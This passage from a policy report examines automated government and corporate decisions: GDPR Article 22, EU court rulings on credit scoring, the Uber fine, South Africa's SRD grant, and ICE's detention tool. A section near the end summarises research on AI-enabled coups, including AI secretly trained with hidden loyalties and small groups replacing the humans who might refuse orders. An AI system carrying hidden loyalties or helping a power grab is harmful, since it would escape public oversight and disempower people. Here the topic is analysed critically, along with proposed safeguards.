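The notice and the opt-out come before the decision takes effect, and the human appeal comes after. A company that doesn't want to run a second, manual process has a reason to offer the appeal instead of the opt-out, and a rejected job applicant may then win the appeal after somebody else has started work. The rules don't apply to government agencies, so someone in Marta's position in California would have to rely on *Goldberg*.

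### Europe's restriction on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes by itself. In 1978, France had already barred judges from basing an assessment of a person's behaviour on automated processing alone.

Article 22 applies to a decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. Stopping a benefit is a legal effect. The regulation's preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online loan application as a similarly significant effect.

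A company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having somebody click "approve" on every score, because guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 require the human involvement to be meaningful. The guidelines also treat the article as a ban rather than a right that people have to invoke. The company is therefore bound from the first day, even if the person doesn't yet know that software is deciding about her and so can't object.

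Three exceptions allow an organisation to let software decide: if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, also require explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

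A benefit office would normally rely on a law, so Marta's protection depends on the safeguards her parliament wrote into that law. Even the minimum safeguards for decisions based on a contract or consent would not have been enough for her. The GDPR doesn't require an organisation to delay a decision's effect while a person reviews the case. It normally allows the organisation a month to respond to a request, or up to three months in complicated cases, and Marta had only 14 days. Many people would never make the request anyway. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, cites a survey by the Dutch data protection authority in which nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention.

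### The credit score and the trade secret

Two organisations used to be able to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between them. A credit bureau could say it only calculated a score, and the bank could say its staff made the decision. The customer then had nobody to ask for a proper explanation, because the bank didn't know how the bureau had calculated the score.

The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau (C-634/21). By Rijo's summary, the score is itself an automated decision if the bank or landlord who receives it "draws strongly" on it. The bureau therefore needs a legal exception to produce the score and has to explain it. The ruling could be useful well beyond lending, since many offices buy a score from one company and leave their own staff to act on it. A court would still have to establish how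 strongly the staff relied on the score, which takes evidence and time.

The second ruling, of 27 February 2025, concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because her credit was too weak according to an automated check. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the credit agency objected that its method was a trade secret.

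The court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation and so has the same weaknesses. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the authority or the court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right. A European judge can now examine this material and decide how much of it to disclose to the person, whereas the judges in Eric Loomis's case did not know how COMPAS worked.

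Neither ruling makes the explanation arrive earlier. At the end of a lawsuit in May 2025, an Austrian court applied the second ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to comply. In November 2025, a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores, almost two years after the European ruling. A loan applicant can use such an explanation in her next application, but the house she wanted to buy has probably been sold by then.

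### The AI Act and the plan to rewrite Article 22

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (quoted in Douglas, 2025, *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*). Unlike the GDPR's right, it also covers decisions that a person made with the help of an AI system. HMRC's argument that its staff, not software, suspended the payments would therefore not rule out this right.

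It is narrower in other respects. It covers only uses that the act lists as high-risk, including welfare benefits, credit and hiring. A program that follows rules written entirely by people generally doesn't count as AI under the act, so a coded earnings limit like the one that stopped Ines's payment would not be covered. It also provides only an explanation of a decision already taken, not the power to change it. Douglas doubts that the explanation will be reliable if the model is too complex to trace, and would allow full automation only with models that people can interpret.

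The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The right applies only to high-risk systems, so a claimant probably can't count on it before the first of those dates.

Article 22 may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing it from a restriction into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. At present, a company that relies on the contract exception has to show that automation is necessary, which is difficult if a person could have made the decision instead. PPC Land reports that under the proposed text, this would no longer prevent the company from using the exception. As of August 2026 the proposal had not been adopted, so the existing article applies.

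### Six years for Uber's drivers

The largest case under Article 22 shows how slow enforcement limits the protection a ban provides. In 2020 a French human-rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French data protection regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The complaint covered several matters, including the automatic blocking of drivers' accounts, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch regulator took over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. It began investigating in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. On 21 August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000.

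From 2018 to 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to raise the fare or accepting trips they didn't mean to complete. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently. The regulator found that no human had intervened in any of these decisions and that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about them. Blocked drivers could no longer earn anything through Uber, so the decisions clearly had a significant effect.

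Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters, in a report published by CNA, that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never closed those accounts permanently without human review, and that it had never automated permanent removals. The last claim contradicts the regulator. Records of who opened each driver's file before the account closed, and how long they had it open, should settle that disagreement. Uber also told the Associated Press, as the AJC reported, that it had dropped the policies "years ago", and the regulator agrees that the conduct has stopped.

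Uber is appealing the fine as disproportionate because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That would be about €6.5 million per driver, but the count excludes other years and everyone suspended over suspected fraud. The regulator based the fine on Uber's turnover, setting it at about 1.85 per cent when the maximum is 4 per cent. The fine may be overturned on appeal. Close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled or were under challenge, according to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land.

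From May 2018, Article 22 required a person to look at each case before a driver's account was closed, but a driver blocked that summer waited about eight years for a regulator to find that the block was illegal. The fine came roughly six years after the complaint and almost four after the conduct ended, and drivers get none of it. A Swiss group that helped them obtain their data is now preparing a class action for compensation.

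The fine may do more for future drivers, because a company that risks losing hundreds of millions has a strong reason to put a reviewer in place beforehand. But this works only if companies expect to be fined, and the Dutch regulator rarely fines anybody. Somebody whose account closes tonight needs a faster remedy, such as a court order that restores it until a person has reviewed the case.

### Britain moves to safeguards

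The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it on 5 February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D of its own version of the GDPR. They work like this:

- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and a significant decision as one with a legal or similarly significant effect.
- Article 22B keeps a restriction for decisions that use sensitive data, such as those on health.
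- Article 22C requires safeguards for all significant automated decisions. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.
- Article 22D lets the government make further rules, including on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

The main change is to the default rule. A lender in Paris needs an exception before it lets software decide, while a lender in London may normally go ahead if it provides the safeguards. A customer who complains may get much the same treatment in both cities, but a decision that nobody complains about is still illegal in Paris without an exception and usually legal in London.

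The EU's restriction covers approvals as well as refusals. The British approach has some merit for approvals, since few people want to wait for a human to confirm a favourable decision. Britain could have lifted the restriction only for approvals, but its new articles treat both alike. None of the Article 22C safeguards requires the organisation to postpone a decision's effect, so Britain has removed the part of the old rule that applied before the decision, and the parts it kept mostly apply afterwards.

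Applied to all these laws, the test gives the following results.

| Rule | Before or after the effect? | Who falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| *Goldberg* (US) | Before: notice and a hearing | Anyone not losing welfare payments |
| *Eldridge* (US) | Notice and a written reply before, a hearing after | People dealing with private companies |
| Computer Matching Act (US) | Before: verification, notice, usually 30 days | People matched against private data |
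| California's rules, from 2027 | Notice and opt-out before, appeal and explanation after | People dealing with government |
| GDPR, the Article 22 restriction | Before, if the organisation obeys it | People whose case a human really decided, or where an exception applies |
| GDPR, safeguards and explanations | Mostly after, on request | People who don't know that they can ask |
| AI Act, Article 86 | After | People judged by simple fixed rules |
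| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Mostly after, except for sensitive data | People whose case a human really decided |

Within their limits, the older American rules protect people better before a decision takes effect than the newer European ones do, because they set out what an office must do before it takes something away. The Computer Matching Act covers only comparisons made by computer, but the two court rulings apply equally to offices that use paper records. The European rules cover many more decisions, including those of private companies, but most of their detail concerns what people may ask for afterwards.

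### Who pays for the wait?

Delaying a decision until somebody has reviewed it costs money, and the judges in *Goldberg* disagreed about who should pay. The majority accepted that the state would rarely recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime, but thought it could limit the cost with prompt hearings and good use of staff. Justice Hugo Black objected that the government would have to keep paying people it knew to be cheating. He also predicted that officials who found it hard to remove people from the rolls would investigate new applicants exhaustively before letting them on.

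That objection is serious because the waiting would shift from people who already have a benefit to people who have nothing yet. The majority in *Eldridge* argued that because a welfare budget is limited, the cost of protecting people who turn out to be ineligible may come "out of the pockets of the deserving". It also expected most people to ask for a hearing if their benefits continued until then, whether or not they had a case.

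The size of the burden on each side matters. Suppose an office delays 1,000 suspensions of a €300 monthly benefit by one month, and 600 of the claimants are ineligible. It overpays €180,000, or €1.80 for each of 100,000 other claimants if the loss is spread among them. Suspending the benefits at once would have saved this money, but the 400 eligible claimants would each have gone without €300, and some would have lost their homes. A small loss shared by everybody is easier to bear than ruin for a few, although the new applicants Black described would lose more than €1.80.

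For a single case, the choice depends on how likely the decision is to be wrong and on what can't be put right. Let *e* be the chance that it is wrong, *T* the number of days until the review, *h* the daily harm to someone wrongly cut off, *R* the harm that no correction can reverse, and *w* the daily cost of waiting if the decision is right. Waiting is better when

*e* × (*h* × *T* + *R*) > (1 − *e*) × *w* × *T*.

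Suppose a benefit pays €10 a day, so that *h* and *w* are both €10, and the decision to stop it has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. If the claimant would lose a home worth €8,000 to her and the review takes 90 days, acting first does 0.1 × (900 + 8,000) = €890 of expected harm, while waiting costs 0.9 × 900 = €810, which is only slightly better. If the review takes 30 days, acting first still does €830 of expected harm, because she loses the home on day 14, before the review ends, but waiting costs only €270. A faster review therefore makes it much cheaper to keep paying people, which supports the majority's answer in *Goldberg*. If the claimant has savings, so that *R* is zero, acting first with a 30-day review does only €30 of expected harm and is clearly better than waiting.

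### When acting first is right

Sometimes *w* is very large. The *Goldberg* opinion lists cases in which American officials may act first and hold the hearing later, such as seizing food unfit to eat. The Computer Matching Act also lets an agency act without the usual wait if public health or safety is at risk. If a passenger reports that an Uber driver attacked her, the company should block him that night and hear his side within days.

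An office should be able to freeze payments before giving notice when it suspects that one person has drawn 500 benefits under invented names. Such fraud costs the state 500 times the normal *w*, the money may leave the country during a notice period, and no real claimant goes hungry if the payments stop. But a mismatch in one named person's records is not an emergency, and the Computer Matching Act's exception for urgent cases doesn't mention fraud. Michigan's false fraud findings are a warning against letting an office act first whenever its software suspects fraud, because the office could then avoid any waiting period by labelling its mistakes as fraud.

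The decision-maker can often take a milder step. Uber could have held back the disputed part of a fare and let the driver keep working while somebody checked the route. A benefit office could suspend a suspicious back payment and still pay the monthly rent.

Severity and reversibility could then set the order of events:

- If the loss would be severe and hard to reverse, such as a home or nursing care, a person should check the decision first, and nothing should change until then.
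- If it would be severe but reversible for a while, the office could act after a short notice, with emergency payments and a hearing before the damage becomes permanent.
- If it would be small but hard to reverse, a notice and time to reply are probably enough.
- If it would be small and easy to reverse, the office can act at once and correct its mistakes with interest.

This scheme works much better for people who would lose something they already have than for people who are refused something new. While Marta's case is under review, the office can keep paying her. A first-time applicant has no payment to keep, and a rejected job applicant can't start work while somebody reconsiders her test score. Delay harms these people whichever way the decision goes, so they need a quick answer or, where the need is urgent, a provisional payment.

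It also leaves open who counts as being at risk. In *Goldberg* and *Eldridge*, the Court decided this by type of benefit, which is easy to apply but put Eldridge himself in the wrong group. An office could instead ask in its notice whether the person would be unable to pay for rent, food or medicine if the payment stopped. Anyone who answered yes would keep being paid until the hearing. Some people would lie, and somebody would still need to check the records of those who didn't open the letter before their payments stopped. Marta could have answered the question in a minute, and the office would have known on day 1 that it had two weeks.

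## How can those in power use decisions that nobody can question in time?

Once Marta's office knows she has two weeks, it can hurry, or it can wait for her to give up. If she gives up, it keeps the money. Most of the failures so far look like haste or poor data, but a decision nobody can question in time can also benefit whoever controls it. Those in power can save money because claiming is difficult, change a policy by changing a setting, spread the blame, hide weaknesses, or rely less on staff who might refuse an order. All of these uses are documented except the last, which is still mostly a forecast.

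### A grant that eighteen million people could claim

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to working-age adults with almost no income. The government introduced it in May 2020, and more than 16 million people benefited early on. New rules in April 2022 required people to apply online and gave an automated bank check priority over government records. The software adds up each month's deposits into an applicant's account and refuses anyone who received more than the income limit, now R624.

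The software can't tell what a deposit was for. Busisiwe Kamolane-Kgadima and Blossom Matizirofa, of a legal centre that took part in the later court case, gave the example in Daily Maverick of an unemployed person who is refused the grant because relatives sent money for an aunt's funeral. An undertaker's invoice would show what the money was for, but the rules allowed appeals only online and without new evidence.

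Between March and April 2022, applications for the grant fell from more than 15.8 million to about 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, according to the High Court judge Leonard Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. These figures don't measure the effect of the online form or the bank check, because the same rules cut the income limit from R595 to R350. The government raised the limit to R624 that August after a lawsuit, but in March 2023 it approved only 8.3 million of 14 million applications. The Treasury then cut the grant's budget from R44 billion to R36 billion.

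Each eligible person who never gets the grant saves the state R4,440 a year. Campaigners estimate that the online-only system shuts out about 14 per cent of eligible people, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). The government estimates that about 18.3 million people are eligible, so shutting out 14 per cent would exclude about 2.6 million people and save the state R11.4 billion a year, though some of them might fail other checks. Robodebt similarly brought in money from people who couldn't find old payslips, and WISeR's contractors earn money from refusals that nobody overturns.

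In January 2025 Twala ruled several of the rules unconstitutional. He agreed that public money needs protection against fraud, but found that the government databases were out of date and that the state knew this but kept using them. He concluded that continuing the bank check was "intended to reduce the number of beneficiaries". The Treasury denied any hidden purpose and said the online process was meant to prevent fraud and exclude people who didn't qualify. The government conceded that the appeals were too narrow.

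The government appealed, so the ruling has not yet changed the system (Sowetan, *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant*, 2026). At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the state's lawyers said that human decisions for the roughly 15 million people on the system would cause "administrative paralysis", and that anyone wrongly excluded could appeal. Judge Pieter Meyer asked why people too poor to buy a phone couldn't get help at an office (Damons, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*, 2026).

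*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the campaigners told the court that the databases had a 33 per cent error rate and that 99 per cent of appeals failed. The failure rate of appeals would be poor evidence that the refusals were right, because a tribunal that sees only the data the software used will usually reach the same answer.

The cost is a serious concern. If the ruling stands, the Treasury estimates that the grant could cost R74 billion a year instead of about R36 billion, according to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Extended for Another Year, Minister Announces*. The Treasury's lawyer had told the appeal judges that the changes the campaigners wanted could cost R93 billion to R139 billion. A government that decides it can't afford this could lower the income limit openly and defend the decision to voters. Obstacles to getting the grant save the same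 money without anyone having to announce a cut. They also make need look smaller than it is. In October 2026 the government trimmed the grant's budget again because fewer people than expected were receiving it.

The appeal court had still not ruled by late November, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. Someone wrongly refused the grant every month since Twala's ruling would have lost about R8,000 by then.

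### The missing option on the screen

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains and deports migrants in the United States, uses a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment to help officers decide whom to detain. The government adopted the tool in 2012 partly to reduce detention, according to Koulish and Evans's *Punishing with impunity*. At first it could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor, but in June 2017 ICE removed the option to recommend release.

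The Department of Homeland Security confirmed that it had changed ICE's risk assessment tool to recommend only detention, and said it did so to fit an executive order by President Trump, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. An ICE spokesman said staff could still override the tool, according to a news report quoted in the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*.

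In practice they seldom did. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* used the suddenness of the change to estimate its effect, and found that the change cut releases from about 10 per cent of decisions to about 5 per cent, so about 50 more people were detained for every 1,000 decisions. Neither the law nor the officers' formal power to release people had changed.

Officers had already begun rejecting the tool's recommendations in February 2017, four months before ICE altered it, according to *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020). The change made what some officers were already doing the default for all of them.

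Accounts differ on what the tool could recommend besides detention. The Intercept (2020) reported that government records showed ICE had removed the option of release on bond in 2015. But after the 2017 change, ICE said the tool could still make recommendations about bond, according to Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention*. In 2020, nearly three years after the change, a federal judge in New York ordered the local ICE office to go back to assessing people individually.

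In May 2026, Eli Talbert, a data scientist and army reserve officer, still described the release option as removed. How much officers rely on the tool now is unclear. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) compares the tool with eCAT, which examiners at the Social Security Administration must use for initial decisions on disability claims. eCAT takes the examiner through five legal steps and produces the written explanation that judges later read. If eCAT leaves out a lawful line of reasoning, a judge can't tell whether the examiner rejected that reasoning or never had the chance to consider it.

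Talbert's main example is weaker than the ICE case. The agency once set eCAT to stop examiners from "inadvertently" using rule 204.00 to decide a claim. This changed how examiners applied the law without changing its text. But that rule generally supports refusing a claim, so the setting may well have protected claimants from a common mistake.

Both changes show how an agency can alter a setting without giving the public a chance to object. American agencies must usually publish a draft of a binding rule and accept comments before it affects anyone, but a new setting applies to the next case an official opens. Talbert would require agencies to consider the normal rule-making process if a mandatory tool limits lawful reasoning in important decisions and produces the record that courts rely on. Minor changes to a screen would not trigger this requirement.

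### Blaming the vendor, or the chatbot

Knowledge of the Arkansas home-care system was split among its designer, the vendor and the officials, so each could blame the others. A disabled person whose care hours were cut had nobody who could both explain the cut and reverse it.

Spreading blame across several parties also helps faulty systems stay in use. Calo and Citron reported in 2021 that New York was still using the algorithm from the Arkansas case. If nobody establishes whether the fault was in the formula, the vendor's version or the way the state used it, the next buyer can assume that what they are buying doesn't include the faulty part.

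An organisation can even blame the software. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him.

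Few organisations will try that argument again, but a minister can get much the same benefit by presenting a new system's savings as a policy and the people it wrongly cuts off as a technical problem. The tribunal's answer would work there too. Whoever uses the software to make a decision is responsible for it and can argue with the vendor afterwards, so nobody has to prove who wrote the faulty code.

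### Why keep a formula secret?

Sometimes an organisation could explain its system but chooses not to. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, analyse this using the principal-agent problem from economics. A principal relies on an agent who has his own interests and whose work she can't fully observe, as a car owner relies on a mechanic. They treat the public as the principal and whoever designs or uses the decision software as the agent. They count private employers, landlords and lenders as agents too, because laws such as those against discrimination give them duties to the public.

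The account rests on several assumptions:

- The agent controls how the system works, while the public mostly sees only the results.
- The agent saves money by using a cheap or convenient proxy, and other people bear much of the cost of its errors.
- Disclosure exposes the agent to lawsuits, criticism and competitors, while most of its benefits go to the public.

Under these conditions, an agent will tend to spend too little on accuracy and then resist showing anyone the result. It may say that people would game the system or that competitors would copy it. Those worries can be genuine, but they also serve the agent's interests, so Cofone and Strandburg argue that courts and regulators shouldn't accept them without scrutiny. Even without malice, a bail system can drift towards too much detention, because a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime is probably more likely to end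 up in the newspapers than one who jails someone needlessly.

Cofone and Strandburg's theory suggests looking at the pattern of errors. Two benefit offices could each get 100 out of 1,000 decisions wrong, one with 50 wrongful refusals and 50 wrongful approvals, the other with 90 wrongful refusals and 10 wrongful approvals. They would be equally accurate, but the second office's mistakes would mostly save it money. Cofone and Strandburg would presume that an office with such a lopsided pattern, or with large differences between social groups, should disclose more unless it can justify the pattern. Publishing error rates doesn't help anyone game or copy a system, so neither risk is an excuse for withholding them. More sensitive details could go only to a regulator.

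A lopsided pattern of errors can have a good explanation. An office that worries about making people homeless should wrongly approve more people than it wrongly refuses, and the COMPAS dispute showed that error rates can differ between groups simply because their arrest rates differ. That is a reason to let the office explain the pattern, as Cofone and Strandburg would. A bigger difficulty is that somebody has to find the errors first, and an office that never re-examines its refusals can honestly report that it knows of very few wrongful ones.

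They also assume, for the sake of the analysis, that disclosure to an oversight body leads to accountability. The Ombudsman's first report on Robodebt shows that it may not. In the ICE case, outsiders had to scrutinize the tool. ICE had used it for years before Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, became the first to obtain its algorithm and publish how it worked.

### If nobody has to carry out the order

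In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power and needed soldiers to storm the Russian parliament. Members of an elite KGB unit refused, and the coup soon collapsed. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about a future in which nobody needs to ask the soldiers. Their report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues roughly as follows:

1. People who seize power have so far needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and engineers.
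2. Some of those people may refuse or warn the public, which makes seizing power harder.
3. AI systems may become able to do most of this work.
4. A small group that controlled such systems could then do without the people who might refuse.

The paper identifies three dangers. A head of state or company could deploy AI systems that are loyal to him alone. Somebody could secretly train loyalty into systems that others then trust with important work. Or a small group could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. The paper recommends training AI systems to obey the law and refuse to assist a coup, checking them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems.

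*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without anyone planning it. Governments and companies treat people fairly well partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. If AI takes over most of that work, they will have less reason to do so, much as a government funded by oil depends less on its citizens' taxes. Firms that grow rich from AI could influence laws and culture, making the change harder to reverse. Each replacement of people with AI might look sensible by itself, but people could end up with very little influence over any of these institutions, perhaps permanently.

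Both arguments face objections. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that powerful inventions take decades to spread through high-stakes work, and that people can keep control of AI with fairly ordinary safeguards. They weren't answering either paper directly, but if they are right, institutions would have time to notice the danger and respond. Rivals may also have capable AI, which would make a coup harder, though Davidson and his co-authors argue that this depends on who gets access.

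The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has questioned whether gradual disempowerment is plausible if developers can cheaply make each AI system do what its user intends. People could then ask their own systems to warn them and protect their interests. That is a good reply while people still have votes, money or other bargaining power, but it is less reassuring for someone who has lost them, since excellent advice won't help her much if nobody needs her cooperation.

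Neither argument is yet supported by a real case of the outcome it predicts. Existing cases support the much smaller claim that software can remove officials who once used their judgement when applying a policy. Robodebt removed the officer who used to ring the employer. But ICE's officers still released some people against the tool's recommendation, and others had been pushing for more detention before the tool changed. So human officials are an unreliable protection, but even a mandatory tool hasn't made them irrelevant. For this kind of automation to lead to a coup, AI would have to replace people throughout the police and army, and the courts and other safeguards would also have to fail.

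### When software restrains the officials

Software can also take power away from officials who abuse it. India runs a large public programme that pays rural people for manual work. In the state of Bihar, local officials used to receive money in advance and account for it later, which made it easy to invent workers and keep their wages. Under a new system, officials got the money only after entering the workers' details and the wages due into a database.

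Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues tested the reform in a large field experiment published in 2020. Spending fell by 24 per cent, but the amount of work people did through the programme did not fall. The records contained fewer fake households, and the officials' declared wealth fell by 10 per cent. This is strong evidence that the software reduced theft. It also slowed payments to workers, which harmed honest people.

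Another Indian experiment, by Karthik Muralidharan and colleagues, tested a rule that people in the state of Jharkhand had to prove their identity, usually with a fingerprint, to collect subsidised food. On average the rule did not reduce theft, and people who hadn't previously linked an ID to their ration card lost 10 per cent of their benefits. The government later used the electronic records to work out how much grain the shops should already have. Theft then fell sharply, but recipients also got less food.

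The two experiments differ mainly in who had to satisfy the software before getting anything. In Bihar it was the officials, who had the records and could be stealing, while in Jharkhand it was the recipients, as it is in South Africa.

The ICE tool was also supposed to restrain officials, but it failed because the agency could change the settings itself. A published rule in software binds an agency only if somebody outside has to approve changes, or at least learns about them in time to object. The tool's records were unusually good evidence, though. Researchers obtained years of them under freedom of information law and used them to date the change to June 2017 and measure its effect. The same instruction given to officers by word of mouth would have been much harder to prove. The records did less for the people in detention, who needed somebody to object in 2017.

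### Neglect or intent?

Careless errors can favour an office even if nobody intends them to. Imagine new software with 50 faults that overpay people and 50 that underpay them. Overpayments show up in the office's accounts, so staff fix 45 of the faults that cause them. Underpaid people often don't know or can't prove it, so staff fix only 10 of the faults that underpay. That leaves 5 faults that lose the office money and 40 that save it money. The pattern that Cofone and Strandburg look for is therefore a good reason to investigate an office but weak evidence that anyone planned it.

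What officials knew, and what they did next, is better evidence.

| Evidence | More likely with neglect | More likely with intent |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings before launch | Nobody asked, or the warning got lost | Officials removed it from the papers |
| Response to a proven error | They look for other people affected | They correct only the person who complained |
| A cheap way to prevent the error | They adopt it once they hear of it | They reject it because it would cost them the savings |
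| Forecasts of the savings | These assume that refusals are correct | These count on eligible people giving up |

By these tests, HMRC's child benefit suspensions look mostly like neglect. HMRC knew about gaps in the travel data, which counts against it, but it stopped opening cases within weeks and brought back a payroll check. Robodebt looks much worse, because officials left the legal problem out of the Cabinet proposal and corrected the debts of people who won appeals while continuing to charge others. This proves that they meant to protect the scheme, but not that they wanted to charge people who owed nothing. The Dutch tax authority had a financial motive, but that alone doesn't show that it knew a particular accusation was false. ICE's intent is clear because the government announced it, so the dispute is about whether the policy was lawful.

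The government's purpose is harder to judge in South Africa, where Twala inferred it largely from the decision to keep using checks that the government knew were inaccurate. That decision is strong evidence that the government didn't care enough about wrongful refusals, but a government that was sincerely afraid of fraud might have done the same. Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people* (2026) reports as the judge's finding that the agencies stayed within budget by keeping out deserving people, but in the judgment that claim is part of his summary of the campaigners' argument. A budget based on an internal forecast of how many eligible people each obstacle would exclude would be much stronger evidence of the purpose.

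The remedy depends on whether the office intended the refusals. An office that made an honest mistake may need only better tests and more staff, while one that wants the refusals will probably find another obstacle after a court removes the first. The original intent matters less once an office has proof of an error, because continuing is then a choice. The South African government has already conceded that its appeals were too narrow, so whether it promptly lets people submit an undertaker's invoice will be better evidence of its purpose than its denials in court.
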